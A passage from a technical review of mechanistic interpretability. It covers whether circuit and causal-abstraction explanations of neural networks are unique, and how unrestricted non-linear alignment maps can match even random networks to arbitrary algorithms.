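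| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Groups based on the last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Trained network's states, shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

On the easy version, a network with random weights does almost as well as a trained one, probably because its activations still carry the latest symbols, which nearly determine the state. Without this comparison, the easy version would look like the best evidence that training produces these states. Only the medium version shows a clear benefit from training, and it does so in all five pairs of networks.

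Decoding beliefs gives even less evidence of learning. In the medium version, a linear map recovered the correct beliefs from trained networks with an R² of 0.849. But the error in KL divergence was 0.0246 for trained networks, 0.0247 for untrained ones and 0.0114 for a map that used only the last four symbols. A short history could therefore still explain the decoded beliefs, although clustering that history did not reproduce the transitions.

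X also tested whether the groups form a Markov chain. If they did, knowing the previous group would not improve predictions of the next once the current group was known. In the easy version, knowing the current group improved predictions by 0.104 nats, and knowing the previous one as well added 0.0106. In the medium version, the gains were 0.0323 and 0.0049 nats. The groups are therefore only approximately a Markov chain, as we would expect from the two-state example.

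X used two interventions to test whether the groups affect the output. The first replaced activations with ones from other sequences. Replacements from a different group changed the output more than replacements from the same group. The difference was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. The second intervention replaced the activation at one position with the average activation of a chosen group and compared the output with the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state.

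| KL divergence from the chosen state's symbol probabilities | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Average of the matching group | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Average of a different group | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, only the matching group brought the output closer to the target, so the improvement isn't just an effect of disturbing the network. But a network that responded only to the latest symbol could show the same pattern if its groups corresponded to symbols. These tests are therefore stronger evidence that the groups affect predictions than that they represent hidden states.

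X also gave the procedure the correct number of states and used the states' labels to match the groups, information that researchers wouldn't have with an ordinary language model. After the main experiment, X added a second set of transition probabilities, which gave the same decline from easy to hard.

X suggests that the networks in the hard version may represent predictions smoothly instead of in four distinct regions. A simpler explanation for the lack of distinct states is that the networks may have learned little beyond the average symbol frequencies. We calculate from the published probabilities that, in this version, even a predictor that knew the hidden state would do only 0.0186 nats per symbol better than one that always predicted those frequencies. A network that ignored the sequence could therefore have met the stopping rule's 0.02 threshold. The trained networks were on average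 0.0190 nats worse than the Bayesian predictor.

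## Small networks with every explanation enumerated

The rival explanations so far, such as the lookup table that competes with Bayesian updating, came up because somebody thought of testing them. Méloux and colleagues (2025) instead chose networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained multilayer perceptrons, plain feed-forward networks like the XOR network, to compute Boolean functions. They then asked whether exactly one explanation meets the usual criteria of interpretability research, which would make it identifiable.

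The study covers two ways researchers look for explanations. The first, "where-then-what", finds a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then works out what each unit in it does. An interpretation assigns each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The mapping must be consistent, which means that a given activation value stands for the same bit on every input and each unit's bit follows from the bits that feed into it. The second, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the activations for places where the algorithm passes interchange intervention tests.

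Uniqueness can fail at either step of either strategy, and Méloux and colleagues found all four failures. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm fitted several parts of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were faithful and minimal. It also notes that random networks had many incompatible explanations, so a network can have several without having learned anything.

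### The same exercise on the XOR network

We can do a similar enumeration by hand. We first define a circuit as any subset of the hidden units, with the others set to 0. The textbook XOR network has four such circuits, and only the full pair, h1 and h2, computes XOR, because the network has no redundant units.

Now suppose the hidden layer contains n copies of h1 and n copies of h2, all connected to the output with their original weights. If we keep m copies of h1 and k copies of h2, the score z is m when one input is on and 2m − 2k when both are. The circuit computes XOR if m is at least 1 and k is at least m.

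| Copies of each unit | Possible subsets | Subsets that compute XOR | Of these, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 34 | 9 |
| 4 | 256 | 147 | 16 |

A minimal circuit has one copy of each unit. If the network has two copies of each unit, it contains two minimal circuits with no unit in common. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help us choose between them, because all the minimal circuits have the same size and structure. Training on the outputs wouldn't remove the spare copies either, because every version of the network gives the right answer on every input.

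In the second step, we return to the original network and read one bit from each hidden unit. There are six ways to turn h1's three values into a bit that isn't constant, and two ways for h2's two values. Of the 12 combinations, eight determine the output. In each of the eight, one of the four pairs of bits never occurs, so the output gate can return either 0 or 1 for that pair, which gives 16 consistent interpretations of a two-unit circuit.

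One of them is the OR/AND model, with y = O AND NOT N. Another replaces the last gate with y = O XOR N. The two gates give different outputs only in the contradictory state O = 0 and N = 1, which an experimenter can produce by setting h1 to 0 and h2 to 1. The network then returns 0, which matches the first gate, whereas the XOR gate would return 1.

If we test all six combinations of the two units' values, only four of the 16 interpretations remain. These four differ only in how they assign the labels 0 and 1 to the values of each bit. So for this network, and for interpretations that read one bit from each unit, a few interventions are enough to make the explanation unique except for the choice of labels.

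But the second strategy also covers algorithms that don't have this form. The count model, which reads C from the whole hidden layer, passes the same six tests as the OR/AND model.

The last kind of non-uniqueness, where one algorithm fits in several places, appears once we allow new coordinates. O and N can be read from h1 and h2, or from p = h1 − h2 and q = h2, and both choices give an IIA of 100%. Switching N on for the input (1, 0) produces a different hidden state under each choice. The thresholded output is 0 either way, but the output probabilities are 0.047 and 0.269. Comparing probabilities instead of thresholded outputs can therefore distinguish locations that have the same IIA.

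### An abstraction that names the wrong input

Testing more interventions removed the false interpretations above. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a case where the usual tests fail to rule out a false interpretation. The low-level model has two input bits, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no influence on the output. The only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

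The high-level model is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines Y3. The state map reads Y2 from X3 and Y3 from X5, but it reads Y1 from X2, the input that has no effect. This amounts to claiming that X2 causes the output.

To test the high-level model, we intervene on the intermediate variable. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and we set X3 to 1. The output becomes 1, and the state map gives Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 1. In the high-level model, setting Y2 to 1 when Y1 is 0 gives the same three values. Every other test of this kind also succeeds, so the model counts as a valid abstraction. But if we then supply the input (1, 0), the high-level model predicts 0 and the actual output is 1. The post's author believes that similar formal definitions, including one in *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues, have the same problem.

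One commenter replied that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. For any abstraction valid on a finite set of inputs, we can construct another low-level model that behaves identically on those inputs but violates the abstraction on one new input. The author agreed, called this unsurprising, and said that interpretability researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. But the puzzle was meant to show that the abstraction misdescribes how the output comes about even on the two permitted inputs.

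Another commenter suggested attaching the condition X1 = X2 to the explanation. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, so explanations that hold only for a limited range of inputs can be useful if they state that range. The author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good.

The condition fixes the predictions but leaves the causal claim as wrong as before. Intervening on one input alone would refute the claim. If we start from (0, 0) and set only X1 to 1, the output changes although Y1 stays at 0. Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction includes this test if each input can be set separately, because setting X1 translates to doing nothing in the high-level model. The post's version tests only the intermediate variables, and it allows readers to treat the two inputs as a single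 variable, which makes the single-input test impossible to express. The puzzle is therefore a serious problem for criteria that choose which interventions to consider based on the usual inputs. It is less serious for networks, because a researcher can supply (1, 0).

### Compatible and incompatible abstractions

Only some of these rival explanations contradict each other. Two abstractions of a network are compatible if they make the same predictions wherever both apply, and incompatible if some input or intervention would prove at least one of them wrong.

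The OR/AND and count models are compatible on the six hidden settings. Their state maps are related by a simple rule: C is 0 if O and N are both 0, 1 if only O is 1, and 2 whenever N is 1. The count model merges two states that the OR/AND model keeps apart, and these two states have the same effect on the output. Both models therefore describe the same computation, one in slightly more detail. Asking which of them the network "really" runs is like asking whether a map of a city is more correct at one scale than at another. (Outside the six settings they part ways, as setting h1 to 5 showed.)

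The two output gates, O AND NOT N and O XOR N, are incompatible, although they agree on every input. The claims that X1 causes the output in the puzzle and that X2 causes it are also incompatible. Having two abstractions is a problem only when they are incompatible, because then we don't know what the network would do in some situation, and we may not know which situation it is.

The duplicated XOR network shows that treating one of several true explanations as the only one can also cause harm. Suppose a researcher finds that one copy of h1 and one copy of h2 compute XOR, and reports this pair as "the XOR circuit". Readers can use the report to predict the network's answers correctly every time, but they can't stop the network from computing XOR by disabling the pair, because the other copies still compute it. Disabling the pair would work only if the pair were necessary, and the researcher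 has shown only that it is sufficient.

### Many circuits in language models

Language models have too many parts for a complete enumeration, but researchers can enumerate within a small group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons, using two-step riddles. One riddle leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the 12 neurons' activations from the first step ("Who is the main character?") into the full riddle made the model rank Simba above Scar.

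Across three models, the full group switched the answer in 28 of 32 riddles, and randomly chosen neurons never did. The full group was seldom necessary, since the smallest subset that switched the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer alone.

These pairs need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so any subset whose total effect exceeds the model's preference for the right answer will switch the answer. If the whole group's effect is more than twice that preference, the group may well contain two separate subsets that can each do this. This would also explain why such pairs were common when the preference was weak (13 of 15 riddles) and rarer when it was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results. *All Circuits Lead to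 Rome* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that circuits with few connections in common can give the same answers if many connections each add a little to the score and the right answer leads by a clear margin.

Yavuz also found two explanations that could not both be true. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, 12 chosen neurons might have carried information about the city, or they might have supplied a roughly constant signal that the model needed for every question. Setting them to zero reduced the model's lead for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Either explanation could account for this result. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question, which showed that the neurons supplied the roughly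 constant signal.

Circuits that look different can also compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. An automatic search produced 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which would normally suggest two mechanisms.

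The differences between circuits did not reliably affect the computation. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by disabling components that the two rules used different parts. The same tests detected this difference. The tests can still miss very small advantages, and they did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

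The choice among equivalent circuits matters more when somebody has to rely on a single one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the case of a company that files a circuit as evidence with a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and traces their effects through to the regulatory statement. It concludes, as its subtitle states, that the circuit-level evidence does not survive this variation.

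### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Pluralists reply that a network can have many good explanations because people ask different questions about it. *The Dead Salmons* makes this precise. An interpretability task consists of a set of questions about the network with weights μ, a class of permitted explanations E, and a measure of error D. The score of an explanation e is its average error,

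L(e) = average over questions q, weighted by μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

and the task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has the lowest score, perhaps apart from harmless relabelling. Researchers are free to choose the task, but once they have chosen it, the network determines which explanations are best.

In the XOR enumeration, 16 interpretations tied for first place when ordinary inputs were the only questions. Adding the six hidden settings left one, up to relabelling. Allowing models that read from the whole layer produced a new tie, with the count model. If some explanation is correct on every question, removing questions can never eliminate a rival. When a tie remains, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of an arbitrary one.

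Under pluralism, the count and OR/AND models can both be correct. O XOR N is still incorrect, because it is wrong about a question that its defender may have left out.

A second, pragmatic reply is that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this standard and suggest that uniqueness may matter only to people who want more than prediction and control. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test and fail elsewhere. This requires a limited form of identifiability. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't distinguish them. For many purposes that doesn't matter, but anyone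 who plans to use a magnet has to know which is which.

How much has to be identified depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting inputs into two classes requires only that the classes stay linearly separable. Steering a model requires finding the subspace that holds a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating individual elements within that subspace. The pragmatic reply therefore justifies using the duplicated XOR circuit to predict answers, but not to switch the behaviour off.

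Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the realist view that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They also hold that the resulting claims should be falsifiable. Realism is consistent with finding many candidate explanations, since most of them may be false. But as *The Dead Salmons* points out, a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true one. Simplicity can help with the choice, but it can't distinguish between two minimal circuits that are exact copies of each other.

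### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

Even if a network's explanation isn't unique, we may still be able to say that two networks share the same explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls this interpretive equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the OR/AND and count models are not equivalent, even though they are compatible on the XOR network. A network with a single hidden unit that holds a + b could implement the count model, but it has no separate places for O and N.

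Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so the test relies on samples. It takes two networks and makes variants of each by changing components that play no part in the behaviour. It then checks whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. Resemblance here means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if a network's own variants are closer only half the time, which makes the two networks indistinguishable, and 0 if they are always closer.

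Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, who devised the test, first tried it on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the test also detected similarity between different algorithms of the same type.

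Sun and Toneva next compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on working out which of two people receives something. Earlier research had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the result holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the findings to one many times its size. Two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

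This approach can support claims that two networks perform a task the same way, because those claims don't require choosing between the OR/AND and count explanations. It still depends on circuits, because making variants requires knowing which components can be changed safely. It also depends on which alignment maps are permitted, because equivalence is meaningless if unrestricted maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

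### When two descriptions must be translatable

The remaining reply comes from probability theory. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable quantities, X1 and X2, but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob has chosen.

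Both observers' variables must satisfy mediation, meaning that X1 and X2 are independent once we know the hidden variable. For example, the bias of a coin mediates between two batches of tosses. Alice's variable must also satisfy redundancy, meaning that X1 and X2 each determine it on their own. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because we can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and distant portions are nearly independent once we know it.

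If Alice has a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it. This is because X1 and X2 each contain all the information in Alice's variable, and Bob's variable must contain all the information they share. Conversely, if Alice's variable is determined by any mediating variable Bob might use, it must be a function of X1 and also of X2, since Bob could use either one and each mediates trivially. This is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which Bob's variable almost determines Alice's when the conditions are slightly violated.

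The XOR network has a natural latent, N ("a and b"), if we take h1 and h2 as the observables. Each unit determines N, which is 1 exactly when h1 = 2 and exactly when h2 = 1. The two units are independent given N, because N = 1 fixes both and N = 0 fixes h2. Any hidden variable that accounts for the relationship between h1 and h2 must therefore determine N. The count C does, since N is 1 exactly when C = 2. The one-sided model has L = R = 0 on both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so L and R don't determine N and can't account for the relationship.

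The guarantee covers N but not O or C, and in many systems it covers nothing. An exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 share some quantity that each determines with certainty, and are independent given that quantity. Two bits that agree 90% of the time have no such quantity. Where a natural latent exists, part of the explanation is common to every adequate model, even if the rest differs.

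The theorem concerns what the observers predict when nobody intervenes. If we set h1 and h2 both to 1 in the XOR network, h1 indicates that N is 0 and h2 indicates that N is 1. N, the variable that every observer had to agree on, no longer has a definite value, so two models that both contained it can make different predictions about what happens next.

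## Random networks matched to algorithms by unrestricted maps

An alignment map rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and its definition requires only that the map be invertible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel prove that this requirement is much too weak, because under it almost every network counts as implementing almost every algorithm that gives the same answers.

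Sutter and colleagues use a criterion close to what researchers test in practice. It is the distributed version of constructive abstraction, with an alignment map for each layer, except that the tests swap in only values that some input produces, either directly or after other such swaps. The network and the algorithm receive the same inputs, and the network's answer is the output with the highest probability. They call an algorithm that passes every such test an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network.

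### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem states that any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it requires | What can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | Inputs that can be any real numbers |
| Injective layers | Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | ReLU units and narrow layers, which can merge inputs |
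| Surjective outputs | In every layer, for each possible answer, some activations make that answer the clear winner | A last layer too narrow to let every word in a large vocabulary win |
| Matchable orderings | The network has room to give each high-level variable a unit of its own, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer | Very small networks |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task | Untrained networks |

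Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption. For injectivity, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely maps different inputs to different activations. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight took one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of doing so. The probability that this happens for any pair of inputs is also zero, because there are only countably many pairs. The proof treats activations as real numbers and ignores computer rounding.

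The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task that the network solves. The theorem covers all of these, however strange their intermediate steps, but it can't match an addition network to a sorting algorithm, because the two give different answers.

### Why the proof works

For a single layer and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, we can always choose new coordinates so that each one alone identifies the input, including the spare coordinate not assigned to the variable. This works because there are countably many hidden states to label and uncountably many real numbers to use as labels. To read the high-level variable from its coordinate, we look up which input the number stands for and run the algorithm on that input.

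Now we replace the variable's coordinate for a base input with its value for a source input. That coordinate then identifies the source, while the spare coordinate still identifies the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we are free to choose which activations it maps back to. We choose activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, which surjectivity guarantees exist. Because a network's outputs change continuously, nearby activations give the same answer, so there are always unused ones and the map remains invertible. For algorithms with more steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

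The alignment map therefore contains a table of the right answer for every combination of base and source inputs. The network supplies only a distinct label for each input and a way of producing each answer, and the map uses the labels to select the answer.

This undermines the part of an implementation claim about where the network represents each high-level variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the related point that an exact transformation shows that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but not where the network represents each variable. In the proof, every coordinate contains the whole input, so we could assign any variable to any coordinate.

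### A 1% change to the XOR network

The hidden layer of the XOR network is not injective, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a hidden state. We used this to rule out the one-sided model, and it also gives us a claim that fails interchange interventions under every alignment map. A fourth candidate, the copy model, stores K = a and then computes y = K XOR b. If we swap K from a source into a base, the output should be the source's a XOR the base's b.

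With base (0, 0), the copy model predicts 0 for the source (0, 1) and 1 for the source (1, 0). The network receives the same activations from both sources, so one of these swaps must fail. Checking all 16 pairs of base and source shows that no alignment map can get more than 10 right, so the copy model's IIA is at most 62.5%.

Suppose we change one weight by 1%, so that h1 = ReLU(a + 1.01·b). The hidden states for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (0, 0), (1.01, 0), (1, 0) and (2.01, 1), which are all different. The thresholded answers stay the same, and all five assumptions hold.

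To build the map from the proof, we number the four inputs from 0 to 3 and give each hidden state two new coordinates, k and r, both equal to its input's number. We read K from k and leave r as the spare. Swapping k between different inputs produces 12 new combinations, and we assign each one to an unused hidden state with the right output. Four of them could look like this:

| Base | Source | (k, r) after the swap | Copy model's prediction | Hidden state we assign | Network's output |
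|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 3) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |

Once we have filled in the other eight, the copy model has an IIA of 100%. But we could have built a map for any of the 2^12 = 4,096 ways to assign outputs to the 12 swaps. The perfect score is no evidence for the copy model, because no prediction about these swaps could have failed.

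A linear alignment map can't do this. The output score z is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so after a linear swap it is the sum of a part p from the source and a part q from the base. Let p0 and p1 be the parts from a source with a = 0 and a source with a = 1, and let q0 and q1 be the parts from a base with b = 0 and a base with b = 1. The copy model requires p0 + q0 and p1 + q1 to be below 0.5, and p0 + q1 and p1 + q0 to be at least 0.5. Both pairs of sums add up to p0 + p1 + q0 + q1, which would have to be both below 1 and at least 1, so at least one of the four swaps fails. The 16 pairs split into four such groups, so a linear map can't take the copy model above 75%.

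### Can training find these maps?

Even when a map provably exists, it may not be possible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of three kinds and compared their IIA on test data. For identity maps, they left the units unchanged and searched for the best ones to swap. Linear maps rotate or reflect the layer, as in distributed alignment search. For non-linear maps, they used reversible residual networks (RevNets), whose calculations can be run backwards. Adding layers or units to a RevNet makes it more powerful.

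Sutter and colleagues' main task, hierarchical equality, came from the first tests of distributed alignment search. The network receives two pairs of vectors and must judge whether both pairs, or neither, contain equal vectors. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units to more than 99% accuracy and tested three algorithms. The first computes both equalities before comparing them. The second computes only the left equality as a separate step. The third copies the first vector, then computes the rest in one step.

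With linear maps, the two equality-based algorithms scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the network had stopped storing the separate equalities by then. With RevNets, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer, so the scores no longer suggested where the equalities were stored. With the most powerful RevNets, the algorithm that computes both equalities also scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

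The algorithm that copies the first vector stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, no better than guessing. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, in ten repetitions, so the trained network appears to be injective. When they trained the RevNet on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples. With the full training set, it never exceeded 55% even on its training examples, so it could not memorise the large table that the proof requires.

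The distances between hidden states suggest why the table is so hard to learn. The closest pairs of inputs that differed in at least one of the two equalities were about twice as far apart as the closest pairs that agreed on both, and about 45 times as far apart in the third hidden layer. The network still distinguishes inputs that differ only in irrelevant details, but the differences are so small that a RevNet has trouble using them.

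In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. The input was six vectors in three pairs, and the task was to decide whether the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair also matches. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks for each outer pair whether both it and the middle pair match, and then whether this holds for either outer pair. The other, And-Or, first checks whether either outer pair matches and then whether the middle pair also matches. They trained one network to use And-Or-And in its second layer and another to use And-Or.

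In that layer, identity and linear maps gave the intended algorithm an almost perfect score. The rival algorithm scored about 75% in the network trained for And-Or-And and about 65% in the one trained for And-Or. With RevNets, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the random-network results, because the researchers had trained a difference into these networks, and it showed up with the simpler maps but disappeared with the more powerful RevNets.

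### Language models that can't do the task

The same thing happened with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task, known as indirect object identification, was again to work out which of two people receives something. If Juana and Kristi are at a bar and Kristi gives a mango to someone, the answer is Juana. The algorithm works out whether the giver is named first or second, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues swapped this intermediate variable in the middle layer of each model.

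Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet RevNets matched the algorithm to models of all sizes, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes it harder for the RevNet to extract the necessary information. If so, the score measured how easily a RevNet could recover the input from the activations, which has little to do with whether the model uses the algorithm.

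The theorem doesn't strictly cover these cases, because a random network doesn't solve the task, but the proof shows why the scores can still be high. Within a single layer, the proof requires correct answers only for runs without a swap, where the alignment map has no effect. Swaps between different inputs produce combinations that the map can send anywhere, and IIA is computed from those swaps. Checking the network's ordinary accuracy alongside its IIA can catch this failure, but it would not have helped with the networks trained for And-Or or And-Or-And, which solved their task.

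In the largest model, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, the score clearly depended on the complexity of the map. An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% even before training began, and continued to do so throughout. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

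### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

The philosophers Putnam and Searle had already raised this problem when they argued that almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Suppose a stone passes through the states s1, s2 and s3, and a program passes through the states A, B and A. If we label s1 and s3 as A and s2 as B, the stone has gone through the program's states in the right order. These labels cover only one run and treat the state of the whole stone as a single unit. Chalmers replied that the causal relations among an object's parts must mirror those in the computation, and that each component of the computation's state must correspond to a separate part.

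Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, because it still holds under these demands. The alignment map provides a separate coordinate for each high-level variable, and the swaps test what would happen if a variable had a different value. However, the theorem requires stronger assumptions about a network than Putnam made about a stone, and the original XOR network doesn't meet them. The proof also relies on a loose definition of a part, and it no longer works if the parts have to be the network's own units, as in a constructive abstraction without an alignment map.

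### New inputs as a check on the map

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it is tailored to every combination of inputs. They measured IIA on held-out examples, the usual check for overfitting, but RevNets passed even on random networks, so this check isn't enough.

The trained and random networks did differ on a harder version of the test. In the main experiments with language models, the training and test data shared no sentences but used the same names. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with different names in the two sets. They could no longer find a map for the random network that worked on the test names. For the trained network, the RevNet still scored 100% and the linear map scored reasonably well. Apparently, the random network's map had learned something about particular names,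 while the trained network's map had found something that the model computes for names in general.

This is the best available reply to the theorem, though it rests on one model and one task. The networks trained for And-Or and And-Or-And show its limits. Their inputs were random vectors of real numbers, so practically every test input was new, yet the wrong algorithm still passed. Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training data, but not one that has learned a general rule of its own, such as how to convert the steps of one algorithm into those of another.

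A failed search is also inconclusive. The RevNets for language models often showed no progress for thousands of training steps and then improved suddenly. Sutter and colleagues tried five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random starting point, and found no good map for one of the versions that had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

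### Limiting how complex the map can be

Another response is to penalise complicated maps. Researchers tried this earlier with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself, so its success doesn't show that the network represents the property. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting accuracy at each level of probe complexity, and Voita and Titov proposed measuring the shortest description of the labels that the probe allows. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the debate.

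Hewitt and Liang's check has an equivalent for alignment maps. For the altered XOR network, it tests whether the map could also fit arbitrary outputs for the 12 swaps. An unrestricted map fits all 4,096 possibilities, so the check correctly rejects it. But the RevNets that hid the difference between And-Or and And-Or-And were fitting two sensible algorithms for the same task, which a map might do even if it can't fit arbitrary outputs.

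Reporting the whole trade-off between complexity and accuracy is more informative than reporting a single score. In the 410-million-parameter model, the simplest map that worked became simpler as training went on, as we would expect if the model was gradually learning the algorithm. But nobody has a principled way to decide how simple a map must be. Sutter and colleagues admit that their intuition favours the linear results here and that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

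Limiting the complexity of the map alone doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because the complexity can also move to the high-level model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows a circuit to count as an interpretation of itself. The map is then as simple as possible, but the explanation is as complicated as the circuit.

Some recent methods avoid learning a map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) cites the result on random networks and fixes its maps in advance. It produces a smaller network by replacing parts of the original, and the state map reads off the activations that remain. A high IIA therefore can't come from a clever choice of coordinates. However, someone still has to explain what the smaller network does.

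*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) evaluates explanations produced by other methods. It tests a high-level model together with its maps, so a researcher who changes a map has to test a new claim. This makes the map explicit but doesn't restrict it. The evaluation usually compares outputs, so a map that contains a table of the right outputs would do well.

Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose allowing only subspaces that are consistent with the rules linguists use to describe a language, and measuring how complicated it is to locate each variable. The linguistic rules provide a reason for the restriction that doesn't depend on the network's score, but it is harder to see where such rules would come from for a task with no established theory.

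### Is information stored linearly?

Most researchers use linear maps, and the theorem does not apply to these. They assume that a network encodes each concept in a linear subspace of its activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Identity maps depend on a stricter hypothesis, that of privileged bases, which gives individual units a special role. Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, the encoding of a concept can take any shape.

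One practical argument for linearity is that later layers can probably use information easily if a linear map can recover it, since they begin by taking weighted sums themselves. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a linear map relates any two minimal networks with ReLU or softplus units that solve the same sufficiently hard tasks. This supports comparing networks with linear maps, but trained networks needn't be minimal, and the theorem doesn't relate a network to an algorithm written in words or logic.

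Training doesn't always favour linear directions equally. *How are linear representations learned* (2026) derives how these directions emerge during training and finds that the result depends on the nonlinear function in the units. The result for erf, a smooth S-shaped function, approaches that of a purely linear network under certain conditions, but the result for ReLU can be very different.

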